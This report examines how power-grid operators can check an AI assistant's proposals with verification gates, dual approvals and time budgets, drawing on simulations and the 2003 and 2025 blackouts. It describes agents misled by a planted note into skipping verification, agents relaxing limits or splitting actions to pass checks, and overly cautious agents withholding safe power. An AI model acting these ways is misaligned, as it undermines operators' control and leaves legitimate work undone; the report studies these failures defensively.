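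False data can also come from an honest mistake. Distribution lines usually have three live conductors, called phases, and company records sometimes list a solar installation on the wrong one. With that error, the conventional gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and Xia's approved 12%. The improvement was smaller because the company uses the same records to identify a smart meter's phase, so the gate applied an accurate meter reading to the wrong conductor.

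The small trial change helped most with this kind of error. The gate carries out a quarter or half of the request, measures the effect and compares it with the prediction. The single controller's 20-megawatt first step on the overloaded line worked the same way. But a trial changes the grid, so it is an actuation and needs approval too, individually or in advance. It can also do harm. Xia found that when the phase records were wrong, trials pushed the voltage over the limit in about 0.1% of cases.

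These results come from one simulated distribution grid. High-voltage grids usually have more meters to check a false reading against, so the same attack may be harder there. The finding about independent evidence has some support from another field. Zheng and colleagues had pairs of language models check software changes, such as restarting jobs or altering access rights, and a change went ahead only if both approved it. They varied whether the second check used a different model, a different source of data, or both.

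| Second check | Unsafe proposals approved |
|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 74.2% |
| Different model, same source | 62.9% |
| Same model, independent source | 33.3% |
| Different model, independent source | 22.9% |

Changing the source of data helped much more than changing the model. The experiments on independently written programs gave companies a reason to check one AI with a different one, but this result suggests that they should look for a different source of data first. The models were small, though. The effect also disappeared in a separate test with financial documents, where the checkers were too weak to judge the evidence, so an independent source helps only if the checker can interpret it.

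### Whether AI agents check for themselves

A good enough AI might notice false data without a gate. Xia tested this with three Anthropic language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Each agent could run the twin, read a limited number of smart meters and make one trial change before deciding on a request. Xia didn't tell the agents about any gate.

The agents did better than Xia had predicted. A simple script that trusted the estimate carried out every unsafe request under false data. The agents read the smart meters in 89 to 100% of episodes without being told to, and when the readings looked too high, they reduced, rejected or escalated the request. Across 174 unsafe requests with false data and no other interference, none of their decisions led to a voltage violation.

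Xia then added a note, apparently from a company that manages solar installations, saying that verification wasn't required. Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading any meters. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all at the solar installations, and missed the places where the twin predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none. So one sentence in the data stopped some of the checking, although the numbers are too small to rank the models.

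Telling the agents in the prompt how to verify a request gave mixed results. With these instructions, none of them approved an unsafe request in full under false data, even with the note. With wrong phase records, Haiku's violations fell from four to one, but Sonnet's rose from one to four and Opus's from none to two. Those differences could be due to chance. The instructions were also simpler than the gate's statistical tests, so an agent could follow them exactly and still approve an unsafe request.

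Applying the gate to the decisions the agents had made without these instructions removed seven violations and added none. It made the decisions only slightly more cautious, because the agents were already cautious. In safe cases with accurate data, they released only 68 to 76% of the solar power requested, while the trusting script combined with the gate released 96%. A company might therefore get more useful work from a less hesitant proposer with a good gate than from a very careful agent.

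In a final experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate's checker as a tool. In half the runs, the models could choose whether to use it. In the other half, the grid accepted only actions that the checker had approved with a token tied to the exact export limits. When the checker was optional, Haiku used it in 93% of episodes and Sonnet used it in all of them.

Requiring agents to use the checker did not reduce violations. Haiku had 10 violations in 164 unsafe cases when the checker was optional and 12 when it was mandatory, and Sonnet had 11 and 14. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Nearly all the violations came from actions that the checker had wrongly approved, mostly because of incorrect phase records, so requiring its use could not have prevented them.

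Enforcement can still be useful. Xia also ran a script that never called the checker. It caused 72 violations when the checker was voluntary and none when it was mandatory, though with the mandatory checker it also released no power. A company can't be sure that its next model will use the checker as consistently as these two, or that a more persuasive note won't change the model's behaviour. But if the agents already use the checker every time, the company will gain more from improving the checker than from making it mandatory.

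Agents are also worse at noticing errors that look normal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with deliberately faulty tools in which agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in 59%. False grid data of the kind Xia studied consists entirely of plausible values.

### What a gate should read and what it should do on rejection

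A gate should take its own reading of whatever the action could push past a limit. For the overloaded line, this is the line's flow. The substations at both ends usually measure it, so if the assistant's estimate relies mainly on one end, the gate can read the other through a separate communication channel. The gate should then subtract the move's predicted effect from that reading and compare the result with the current rating. The effect depends on $s$, so the gate also needs a value of $s$ that doesn't come from the assistant, or a small approved trial move to test it.

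The gate must take the rating from the company's own records. Zhang, Sun and colleagues point out that an agent that can't find a workable plan may relax a limit to get one. If the gate checks the plan against the relaxed limit, the plan passes, and nothing in the log looks wrong. The overloaded line's emergency rating is a real limit, but the assistant has no authority to use it in place of the normal rating.

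Some checks need only a fixed rule. A few lines of code can compare a measurement's timestamp with the clock, which is more reliable than asking a language model whether the data seem recent. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) describes a test on computer networks in which two language models reviewed 24 reports with planted defects, such as an outdated snapshot or a reading that a later one contradicted, and both accepted all 24. But fixed rules catch only the defects that someone has anticipated.

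The gate should choose which evidence to use, following rules set by the company's engineers. When Sonnet chose, it took twelve readings in the wrong places. The gate's method of choosing also matters. Xia's gate picked the meters where the action would raise the voltage most. When it instead picked those where the estimate predicted the highest final voltage, the false data could steer it away from the danger, and unsafe approvals rose from 3.2% to 15%. For the same reason, the assistant shouldn't choose which network twin the gate runs. Rojas and colleagues add that even a trusted calculation needs checking, because it can fail to reach a solution or start from wrong inputs.

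When a proposal fails, TwinGridShield takes no action, lists the limits that the proposal would break and passes the matter to a human operator or a separately certified controller. The list matters because an operator who sees only "rejected" can't tell whether the plan was slightly too small or completely wrong. Rojas and colleagues also want the system to report a failed check rather than silently repair the proposal. If the gate changed 100 megawatts to 107 on its own, it would be making a proposal that nobody had checked.

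The assistant can use the same list to try again, but its second attempt needs just as much checking. Zheng and colleagues gave agents one chance to revise 192 unsafe proposals. The agents still made an unsafe proposal 92% of the time after seeing more data from the original source, and 70% of the time after seeing independent data. The gate should also limit the number of attempts. If each unsafe proposal independently has a 3% chance of passing the check, the chance that at least one of 20 will pass is about 46%.

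The gate should block only the assistant's route to the equipment, so that an operator who disagrees with a rejection can still issue the instruction through the ordinary control system. This lets operators keep controlling the grid if the gate is faulty, but it also lets an operator who trusts the assistant more than the gate carry out a rejected proposal.

On the overloaded line, a rejection from the gate has the same six-minute deadline as a refusal from the transmission company. Xia notes that reading smart meters on demand takes minutes, and a gate on the transmission grid would need faster measurements. If the rejection arrives too late for the plants to respond, the operator may have to open K or cut off customers.

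## Two approvals for high-consequence actions

A gate can stop commands that nobody approved, but one distracted or dishonest operator can still approve a bad command. For the most serious actions, a company can require dual authorisation, which means two separate authorised parties must both approve the action before the equipment moves. As with any approval, each party needs the authority, information and time to decide, and real power to refuse.

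Several familiar practices involve two people but don't meet this test. A second signature on a switching order may show only that a supervisor saw it, perhaps after the breaker had opened. In a repeat-back, the recipient confirms what the caller said without judging whether the action is wise. Separation of duties gives different parties different jobs, as when the AI assistant proposes an action, the operator approves it and the plant carries it out. Only the operator decides whether the action should happen, so there is only one approval.

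The phone call about breaker K comes closer to dual authorisation, but the transmission company's operator can refuse to open K only on the narrow grounds that NERC allows. Dual authorisation would need a second party who can also refuse because they think opening K is a bad idea.

*Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, traces two-person control to the protection of financial assets and defines it as preventing anyone from reaching an asset alone. It can fail when the same criminals gain control of both keyholders. In 1983, robbers at a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow threatened the two guards who could open the vault, whom an insider had identified. In 2004, a gang threatened the families of two bank officials in Belfast, and the two men used their keys to let the gang take £26.5 million. A hacker who controls the server that shows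 proposals to both approvers would have a similar advantage over both.

### What the NIST and IEC standards require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls for government agencies and other organisations. Control AC-3(2) requires an organisation to enforce dual authorisation for the privileged commands or other actions it chooses. The current guidance, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, calls for approval by "two authorized individuals" and describes the control as a defence against insiders. It also suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder.

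NIST has softened its advice on dual authorisation in emergencies. Under the older wording, which Tenable's *AC-3(2)* still shows, organisations do not require it when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. In *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), NIST advises them only to consider the risk of using it in such cases. The catalogue's August 2025 update did not change this control.

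IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for industrial control systems. Part 3-3, whose current edition is still IEC (2013), requires a system to support dual approval for actions that could seriously affect the industrial process. The requirement applies only at security level 4, the highest, which is meant to withstand highly motivated attackers with extensive resources and specialist skills. It also covers only the system's capabilities, so a company could buy a level 4 system and leave dual approval switched off.

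Part 4-2 applies the same requirement to individual components. Its example of an action that needs dual approval is changing a setpoint in a critical process. It advises against dual approval when protecting health, safety or the environment requires an immediate response, such as an emergency shutdown. At levels 3 and 4, components must also let a supervisor override the normal permissions for a limited time. A company therefore has to decide whether this override can replace a missing second approval, which would let a supervisor act alone where the rule requires two people.

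IEC (2026), a draft European amendment to Part 4-2, would apply dual approval to actions that could seriously affect "essential functions". The current text says companies shouldn't use dual approval for immediate responses, while the draft says they typically don't. The draft isn't in force, and CENELEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026) lists it as unpublished, with publication due in August 2027.

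These texts don't settle whether relieving the overloaded line requires two approvals. Fifteen minutes is urgent, but it may be long enough for two people to review a proposal, so the advice on immediate responses doesn't clearly apply. Taken literally, IEC's setpoint example could cover the generation move, although power plants receive new targets throughout the day. The company has to decide for itself which actions need a second approval, and that depends on how much a second approval helps.

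### How many errors a second reviewer catches

Suppose that each of two reviewers misses 10% of wrong proposals. One failure in ten is a common rule of thumb in process safety for an operator who has to act correctly on demand. If the reviewers work independently, both miss the same error in 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or 1%. If the second simply follows the first half the time, they both miss

$$m\,[f + (1-f)\,m] = 0.1 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1) = 0.055$$

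or 5.5%, where $m$ is each reviewer's miss rate and $f$ is the share of cases in which the second follows the first. To keep the joint miss rate below 2%, the second reviewer would have to follow the first in fewer than one case in nine.

Each reviewer may also take less care because someone else is checking. If this doubles both miss rates to 20% and the second reviewer still follows the first reviewer's decision half the time, the pair misses 12%, compared with 10% for one careful reviewer working alone.

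False data reduce the benefit further. In the earlier common-cause example, a fifth of the errors got past any checker who used the same data as the proposer, and a single reviewer missed 28% of errors. A second reviewer who works independently but uses the same data lowers the miss rate only to 20.8%.

### Evidence from flight simulators and hospitals

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared one- and two-person crews in an experiment published in 2000. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the method. The 144 participants were students who used a simple flight simulator, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. An automated aid announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and told the crew how to respond. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. During the session, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

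On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than people working alone. If two people with those error rates had checked independently, and either could have prevented a mistake, they would have missed about 0.6 events and followed about 1.8 wrong instructions. Differences that large would probably have shown up.

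One possible explanation is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort in a group. Skitka cites an earlier study in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

This wasn't a direct test of dual authorisation, because the co-pilot couldn't block the pilot's actions, used the same display and had 75 multiplication problems to work on. Students also have less training than control-room operators, although Skitka reports that automation bias persisted in a related simulator study with professional pilots. That study didn't include pilots working alone for comparison.

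Telling participants that they must verify every instruction from the aid did not significantly reduce errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the display. Participants who were taught about the two kinds of error followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

Hospitals have tried second checks on a much larger scale. In 2016, observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine. For 3,563 of those doses, hospital policy required a second nurse to check the details independently, without hearing the first nurse's answers. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had received a second check compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find errors.

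Nurses made 36 of the required checks, or 1%, independently. In 92.5%, the first nurse gave the second some of the answers, for example by naming the drug. The remaining 6.5% of doses had an incomplete check or none. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 71 without, counting departures from hospital policy as errors. After adjusting for differences in nurses, patients and working conditions, the researchers found no significant link between required checks and the number or severity of errors. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which added up to about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital.

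Optional checks had better results. Nurses asked for one in 416 of 1,577 cases, and those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask, perhaps because they had a specific doubt for the second nurse to look into. But nobody assigned the checks at random, so other differences between the doses could explain the result. The nurses also made too few independent checks for the study to establish whether such checks work.

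The wider medical evidence is mixed. A 2019 review by Koyama and colleagues, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking works better than single-checking. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* replied that hospitals should still use independent checks selectively. In a simulation with planted errors, 7 of 21 nurse pairs assigned to double-check found them, compared with 2 of 22 assigned to single-check. A hospital audit, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, also linked double-checking to lower odds of harmful errors.

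*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, warns that a documented hospital check may not have been independent or attentive. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the barriers to double-checking. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, staff completed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check.

### Independent verification in nuclear plants

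Nuclear plants have procedures meant to keep the second check independent. When the Three Mile Island accident began in 1979, closed valves blocked the emergency water supply to the steam generators, and operators took eight minutes to notice. US regulators later required plants to have a system for verifying that staff had done operating work correctly. They wanted a second qualified person to check measures such as equipment tags, unless this would mean significant radiation exposure.

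In independent verification, one worker sets a valve or breaker and leaves. A second worker then finds the equipment from its label, looks up the required position and checks the actual one, without relying on the first worker's tick on the form. If a mistake would have immediate effects, plants can instead use concurrent verification, in which the two workers stand together and agree on the equipment and the action before either touches anything. The check is less independent because the workers can influence each other, but it can prevent a mistake that a later check would only find after the fact.

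Opening breaker K has an immediate effect, so the second check has to happen before the breaker opens. But the company can use independent verification for work done ahead of time, such as confirming that output 7 at the substation trips K.

Nuclear risk analysts allow for dependence between two checks. In a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Swain and Guttmann put the chance $m$ that a checker with written instructions misses an error in a routine task at 10%. They give formulas for different degrees of dependence between two people. Under "high dependence", the second person has a $(1+m)/2$, or 55%, chance of missing an error that the first missed. Both then miss it 5.5% of the time, the same rate as when the second reviewer follows the first reviewer's decision half the time. Under "moderate dependence", both miss it about 2.3% of the time. Analysts have to judge which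 formula fits, so these figures are assumptions rather than measurements of how well plants' checks work.

For the overloaded line, the company could make the second check more independent by showing the second approver the proposed move but hiding the assistant's prediction of 490 megawatts and the first approver's decision. The second approver would read the flow at the other end of the line and estimate $s$ from how the flow responded to recent changes in generation. If the estimate were 0.75 instead of 0.9, the approver would find that the move was too small and reject it.

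Putting the two approvers in separate rooms helps keep the first from revealing their decision to the second. The second approver also shouldn't report to the first, because it is hard to refuse something your boss has just approved.

### Deciding which actions are material

A second reviewer also rejects some good proposals. Two independent reviewers who each reject 3% of them reject 5.9% together. With the illustrative costs used earlier for a single checker, and assuming that the second review takes two minutes, a second approval is worth having only if

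$$L > \frac{570 + 956}{0.02 \times 0.072} \approx 1{,}060{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

where $L$ is the extra cost of a wrong action. The 570 dollars is the average cost of the second reviewer's wrong rejections, and the 956 is the average cost of the delay. The bottom line is the share of all proposals that are wrong and that only the second reviewer stops. A second approval therefore isn't worthwhile for a mistake that costs 200,000 dollars, but it easily is for one that costs 50 million.

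Nobody can work out these costs for every proposal during a disturbance, so the company needs simpler criteria. One is how many megawatts or customers the action could affect if it went wrong. US utilities have long had to report incidents in which more than 50,000 customers lose power for an hour, and the company could use that number as an initial threshold. The other criteria are whether operators can quickly reverse the action, whether it affects neighbouring systems, and whether it disables protection.

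| Criterion | Moving 100 megawatts of generation | Opening breaker K |
|---|---|---|
| Size if it goes wrong | The line may stay slightly overloaded | Other lines may overload, and one more failure could cause a blackout |
| Reversibility | Plants can return to their old targets within about ten minutes | A synch-check relay may prevent reclosing |
| Neighbouring systems | Probably a small change in flows | Power may move onto a neighbour's lines |
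| Protection | No change | No change, unless an automatic scheme depends on K |

An action should count as material if it meets any one criterion. Opening K could meet three, so it needs two approvals. The generation move normally meets none, so one approval is enough. It could need two if it would shut a plant down completely or use up the area's last spare generation.

Protection needs its own criterion because disabling it doesn't move any power, so the other three criteria can miss the danger. Suppose the assistant proposes turning off a relay that keeps tripping unnecessarily. No customer would lose power, and the operator could turn the relay back on in seconds. But if a fault occurred while the relay was off, the line could stay connected long enough to damage equipment or injure someone. Changing a line rating or one of the gate's limits can be just as risky.

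The same action can be safe one day and dangerous the next, so a fixed list of important breakers isn't enough. The line that set off the 2011 Southwest blackout had tripped two months earlier without causing a cascade. The gate should use current contingency analysis to classify each proposal, and it shouldn't let the assistant label its own proposals as minor. It should also add up related changes. Otherwise, an assistant could divide a 300-megawatt change into six steps that each fall below the threshold.

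### How the gate handles two approvals

The approval token that Mylonas and colleagues built covers one person's decision. For a material action, the gate needs tokens from two different people. This won't work if the operators share a login, because the gate can't distinguish two people from one person approving twice. IEC 62443 allows shared logins for control-room staff at its lowest security level. Each approver therefore needs a separate account, and whoever wrote or edited the proposal shouldn't be able to approve it. Changes to the list of approvers should also need two approvals, or an administrator could create a fake second approver.

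Both tokens must cover exactly the same action. If the second approver agrees to open K only after a plant has lowered its output, that is a new proposal, and the first approver has to consider it too.

Both tokens must also be valid when the gate releases the command. Suppose each lasts five minutes. If the first approver approves two minutes after the line trips and the second approves at six minutes, the gate has one minute to release the command before the first token expires. The second approval shouldn't extend the first token, because the first approver's information is by then four minutes old.

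The gate can send a proposal to the two approvers one after the other or both at once. Sending it to one at a time saves the second approver from reviewing proposals that the first rejects. Sending it to both at once is faster and lets the gate hide each decision until it has both, which helps keep the decisions independent. For breaker K, the speed and independence are probably worth the extra work.

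If the two approvers disagree, the action should not go ahead. A company could instead ask three people and follow the majority. If each person independently misses 10% of wrong proposals and rejects 3% of good ones, a majority vote lets through 2.8% of wrong proposals, compared with 1% when two people must agree. But it rejects only 0.26% of good proposals instead of 5.9%. That could be a reasonable trade on a grid, where rejecting a good proposal can be dangerous. The company has to choose the three people in advance, because an operator who looks for a third opinion after a refusal may pick someone who is likely to say yes.

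If an approver doesn't answer, the gate should treat silence as a refusal. Each shift needs a named deputy, who could work at a backup control centre. For K, the gate should time out about six minutes after the line trips, while the operator still has time to move generation instead. The company should set the rules for emergency exceptions beforehand.

The log should record what each approver saw and decided, and when each opened the proposal. Tenable's *Dual Authorization* describes a related NIST control that requires two people to approve moving or deleting chosen audit records, so that one person can't erase the evidence alone. The company can also use the log to see whether the second approver is checking proposals. With the earlier numbers, an independent second reviewer would wrongly reject nearly 30 of every 1,000 proposals submitted, so if the second approver never rejects anything,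 the company should find out why.

### Whether software can be one of the two approvers

The assistant can't count as an approver of its own proposal, but a different AI model might, as might a gate that runs its own calculation on a network twin.

NIST's phrase "two authorized individuals" most naturally means two people. IEC 62443 is less clear, because it counts software and devices as users and doesn't say that both approvers must be human. The current Part 4-2 says that only "qualified and authorized individuals" should gain access to components to change them, and IEC's draft amendment would extend this to authorised software and devices. That passage doesn't settle whether both approvers must be human, because it covers starting a change rather than approving one.

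The best argument for counting a gate as one of the two approvals is that it makes different mistakes from a person. Xia's gate, which used independent meters, approved about 3% of unsafe requests when other data were false. If an operator misses 10% and the two make unrelated errors, 0.3% would get past both. Xia's gate approved 20% when the attacker had prepared for it, which would raise the combined rate to 2%. That is still below the 5.5% for two people when one follows the other half the time. A gate can also work at night, when there may be only one qualified operator on duty.

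But a gate can check only what its rules and data cover. Its data may not show that a crew is working beside K. The gate is also a weak defence against a dishonest operator, who could cut off a single hospital while keeping every line within its limits. An engineer who can change the gate's settings would in effect control one of the two approvals. And if the company already runs the gate on every proposal, counting it as an approver removes a person without adding a check.

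A second AI model could consider more than a fixed set of rules can, such as crew reports. However, in Zheng and colleagues' tests of small models, even pairs of different models with independent sources of data approved 22.9% of unsafe proposals. Stronger models may do much better, but misleading text could fool both models. A company could let the second model refuse a proposal or raise a question, but not count its agreement as an approval. The model could then cause delays and wrong rejections, but it couldn't replace a human approver.

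The choice depends on what the company is trying to prevent. One person and a gate with independent data may catch more honest mistakes than two people looking at the same screen, but two people protect better against deliberate misuse. Opening K carries both risks, so it should need two people as well as the gate. The generation move needs only one person and the gate. If only one qualified operator is available, that operator and the gate may be the best option for K too, but the log should then record one approval and one passed check.

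## How much time a disturbance leaves for approval

The overloaded line leaves 15 minutes for the whole response, including two approvals if the company requires them. Some other grid events leave half an hour, and some leave less than a second. Whether anyone can approve an action therefore depends first on how fast the danger develops.

### From milliseconds to half an hour

Protective relays are the fastest devices. In the 2011 Southwest blackout, they tripped the first line 43 milliseconds after arcs touched. Overload relays can be slower. In Switzerland in 2003, one disconnected a heavily overloaded line after about four seconds, according to the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) from UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe.

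Frequency control takes seconds to minutes. During the same event, Italy separated from the rest of the European grid, which then had about 6,400 megawatts too much generation. Frequency rose to 0.24 hertz above normal in four seconds, and governors brought it down to 0.19 hertz above normal within a minute.

The next layer is automatic generation control, the central program that sends plants new targets every few seconds. That night it made things worse. Each area's program adjusts its plants until

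$$\Delta P_i + k_i\,\Delta f = 0$$

where $\Delta P_i$ is the area's exports minus its scheduled exports, $\Delta f$ is the frequency error, and $k_i$ is a constant that depends on the area's size. The schedules still included the power for Italy, so exports looked 6,400 megawatts too low, and the programs undid part of the governors' work. UCTE calculated that frequency would have settled about 0.37 hertz too high. Operators in several countries began switching the programs off by hand about two minutes after the separation, and frequency was back to normal in about an hour. Nobody could have approved anything in the first four seconds, but two minutes was enough for people to stop an automatic program that was doing harm.

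Short-term line ratings give operators longer. NERC allows operators at most 30 minutes to get back within its most serious category of limits, where a violation could lead to instability or cascading failures across a wide area. Each of these limits has its own time allowance, which can be shorter.

| Process | Time scale | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| A relay clears a short circuit | Usually under a tenth of a second | Choose the relay's settings beforehand |
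| A relay trips a badly overloaded line | A few seconds or more | Choose the relay's settings beforehand |
| Governors steady the frequency | Seconds to a minute | Watch |
| Automatic generation control | Seconds to several minutes | Switch it off or change its targets |
| Short-term line rating | Minutes, such as 15 | Approve individual actions |
| NERC's most serious limits | 30 minutes at most | Approve individual actions |

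### The time budget for the overloaded line

Approving each action works only if all the steps fit into the time allowed:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{analyse}} + t_{\text{review}} + t_{\text{second}} + t_{\text{call}} + t_{\text{move}} \leq T$$

The terms are the times needed to notice the problem, work out a proposal, review it, get a second approval, give the instructions and physically change the grid. $T$ is the time allowed, 900 seconds for the overloaded line.

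Suppose that moving 100 megawatts of generation would use up the area's last spare capacity, so the move counts as a material action and needs two approvals. The plants assumed earlier change their output by 10 megawatts a minute, so the move alone would take 600 seconds. Suppose instead that the operator can use faster plants, which change their output by 20 megawatts a minute.

| Step | Seconds | Running total |
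|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm and confirm the overload | 60 | 60 |
| Work out the generation move | 120 | 180 |
| First approver reviews it | 180 | 360 |
| Second approver reviews it | 120 | 480 |
| Phone both plants | 60 | 540 |
| Plants move 100 megawatts | 300 | 840 |

That leaves 60 seconds. The line itself has slightly more time, because its flow reaches 500 megawatts at 807 seconds, once the plants have moved about 89 megawatts. With the slower plants, the total would be 1,140 seconds. Dropping the second approval alone wouldn't save enough time, so the operator would also have to shorten the review or find another way to relieve the line.

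One missed call uses up the margin. If the second approver doesn't answer and it takes two minutes to reach the deputy, the plants start at 660 seconds and finish at 960. When the 15 minutes run out, they have moved 80 megawatts and the line is carrying 508. An overload that small may well do no harm, because the flow has been falling for four minutes and the rating is probably somewhat conservative. But the operator can't be sure, and a second missed call would leave the line at 544.

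A revised proposal takes longer. Suppose the second approver finds that $s$, the share of the move that appears on this line, is 0.75 instead of 0.9. The plants would then need to move 107 megawatts, so the approver rejects the proposal at 480 seconds. Another round of analysis and two reviews takes 420 seconds, and the 15 minutes run out before anyone has phoned a plant.

The second approver could instead approve the 100 megawatts as a first step, since it is in the right direction, and ask for a separate proposal for the other 7. One operator phones the plants while a colleague works out the extra amount. If both approvers then review the new proposal at the same time, the second round of calls ends at 840 seconds, just as the plants finish the first move. They complete the other 7 megawatts about 20 seconds later. This works because generation can move in stages, whereas breaker K can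 only be open or closed, and because the control room has enough people to make the calls and prepare the second proposal at the same time.

An AI assistant mainly shortens the first two steps, detection and analysis. The one that Mylonas and colleagues tested responded in about two seconds, so an assistant could plausibly cut these steps from 180 seconds to 20. The total would fall to 680 seconds, which leaves enough time for a missed call but not for a full second round of reviews. Reviewing, phoning and waiting for the plants would still take 660 seconds, however fast the assistant was. The assistant could shorten the reviews by gathering evidence for the approvers, but they would then depend more on its choice of evidence.

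Some of the other time savings don't need AI. Sending the proposal to both approvers at once saves 120 seconds, and electronic instructions could save most of the 60 seconds spent on the phone. The company could also use the time the assistant saves for a longer review instead of acting sooner.

### Italy, 28 September 2003

The Italian blackout began with an overloaded line that could safely carry the overload for about 15 minutes. At 3 a.m. that Sunday, Italy was importing almost 7,000 megawatts, about a quarter of the power it was using. Much of this came through Switzerland, where ETRANS coordinated the grid for the seven companies that owned it. GRTN ran the Italian grid from Rome.

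| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:01:42 | After touching a tree, the Mettlen–Lavorgo line in Switzerland disconnects. Two automatic attempts to restore it have failed. The nearby Sils–Soazza line becomes overloaded. |
| 03:08:23 | Operators try to reconnect the first line by hand. A protective device blocks the attempt because the angle across the line is 42 degrees, above its 30-degree limit. |
| 03:10:47 | ETRANS phones GRTN and asks it to cut Italy's imports by 300 megawatts. |
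| 03:18 | A Swiss grid company decides to switch off a transformer to relieve Sils–Soazza. |
| 03:21 | The import cut takes full effect. |
| 03:25:21 | Sils–Soazza also touches a tree and trips. |
| 03:25:34 | Italy separates from the European grid after its remaining main connections fail. |
| 03:28 | The Italian grid collapses. |

Sils–Soazza's normal limit was 2,400 amps. UCTE later calculated that the line could carry the average current of 2,590 amps for about 15 minutes before its metal reached 80°C, the maximum allowed. At the peak of 2,700 amps, it would reach that temperature in 13 minutes. The 15 minutes ended at about 03:16:42, more than four minutes before the import cut took full effect.

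The Swiss operators had a better option. Italy was using about 3,500 megawatts to pump water uphill into reservoirs, and GRTN could order the pumps to stop within about five minutes. The ETRANS checklist for losing Mettlen–Lavorgo told the operator to phone GRTN and ask it to stop the pumps and raise generation. UCTE concluded that this would have made the grid secure again. Even if ETRANS had waited until 03:10:47 to ask for this and GRTN had needed the full five minutes, the pumps would have stopped at about 03:15:47, with 55 seconds left.

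ETRANS asked for a 300-megawatt cut in Italy's imports because they exceeded the schedule by up to that amount. UCTE found that a cut of that size could have kept the Sils–Soazza line within acceptable limits if it had come within 15 minutes, the weather had been as assumed, and the trees had been far enough from the line. The cut left no margin for error and came too late to keep the line within those limits.

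Faster analysis would not have helped much, because ETRANS had correctly estimated the overload in advance and the right response was already on its checklist. But the operators didn't know that the line could carry the overload for only about 15 minutes. An assistant could have helped by showing a countdown and the request on the checklist to stop the pumps, though a much simpler program could have done the same.

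ETRANS also handled its tasks one at a time. It spent about ten minutes coordinating the attempts to reconnect the first line and the possible Swiss measures before it phoned Rome. Trying to reconnect the line was reasonable, because a line that has touched a tree can usually go back into service. But calling Rome at the same time would have had little downside, since GRTN could have restarted the pumps if the line had come back. ETRANS had one operator on shift that night, and it later planned to have two.

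ETRANS said that during the phone call it had told GRTN about the lost line and the overload, but GRTN said that ETRANS had asked only for the 300-megawatt reduction. Neither company gave the inquiry a recording of the call. If GRTN's account is right, its operators had no reason to treat the request as urgent or to offer more than ETRANS had asked for.

Switzerland's federal energy office, SFOE, blamed Italy for responding too slowly to a request that it said ETRANS had made "immediately". That description is hard to defend, because ETRANS called nine minutes after the first line was lost. But Italy took another ten minutes to respond, and a faster response might have saved the second line.

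Human approval was no use once the Sils–Soazza line had tripped, because the next line failed four seconds later. Voltage in northern Italy then fell so low that power plants began to disconnect, and Italy couldn't run on its own after it separated from the European grid. The last customers waited more than 18 hours for power.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout left much less time for approval. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025 because voltage rose too high, not because a line was overloaded. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, whose findings appeared in March 2026 along with a summary, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

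Operators control high voltage largely through reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering net energy. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage. Power plants can do this, and so can shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect when voltage is high and disconnect when it is low.

Working backwards from the collapse shows when a human decision could still have made a difference. By 12:33:21, all the power lines to France and Morocco had disconnected except a direct-current link to France, which lasted three seconds longer. In the five seconds before 12:33:21, solar and wind plants producing more than 1,600 megawatts had tripped. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and caused more plants to trip. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers to save the rest of the grid,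 started as designed but couldn't stop the collapse.

The first large loss came at 12:32:57, when a transformer near Granada tripped and disconnected 355 megawatts of generation. Spain was cut off from France and Morocco 24 seconds later. More spinning machines wouldn't have slowed the collapse enough to prevent it. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe even with much more inertia.

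The voltage had started to rise at 12:32:00, 57 seconds before the Granada trip. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts. These plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, so they also absorbed less of it as the voltage rose. About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to switch the rest by hand, so they couldn't connect it in time.

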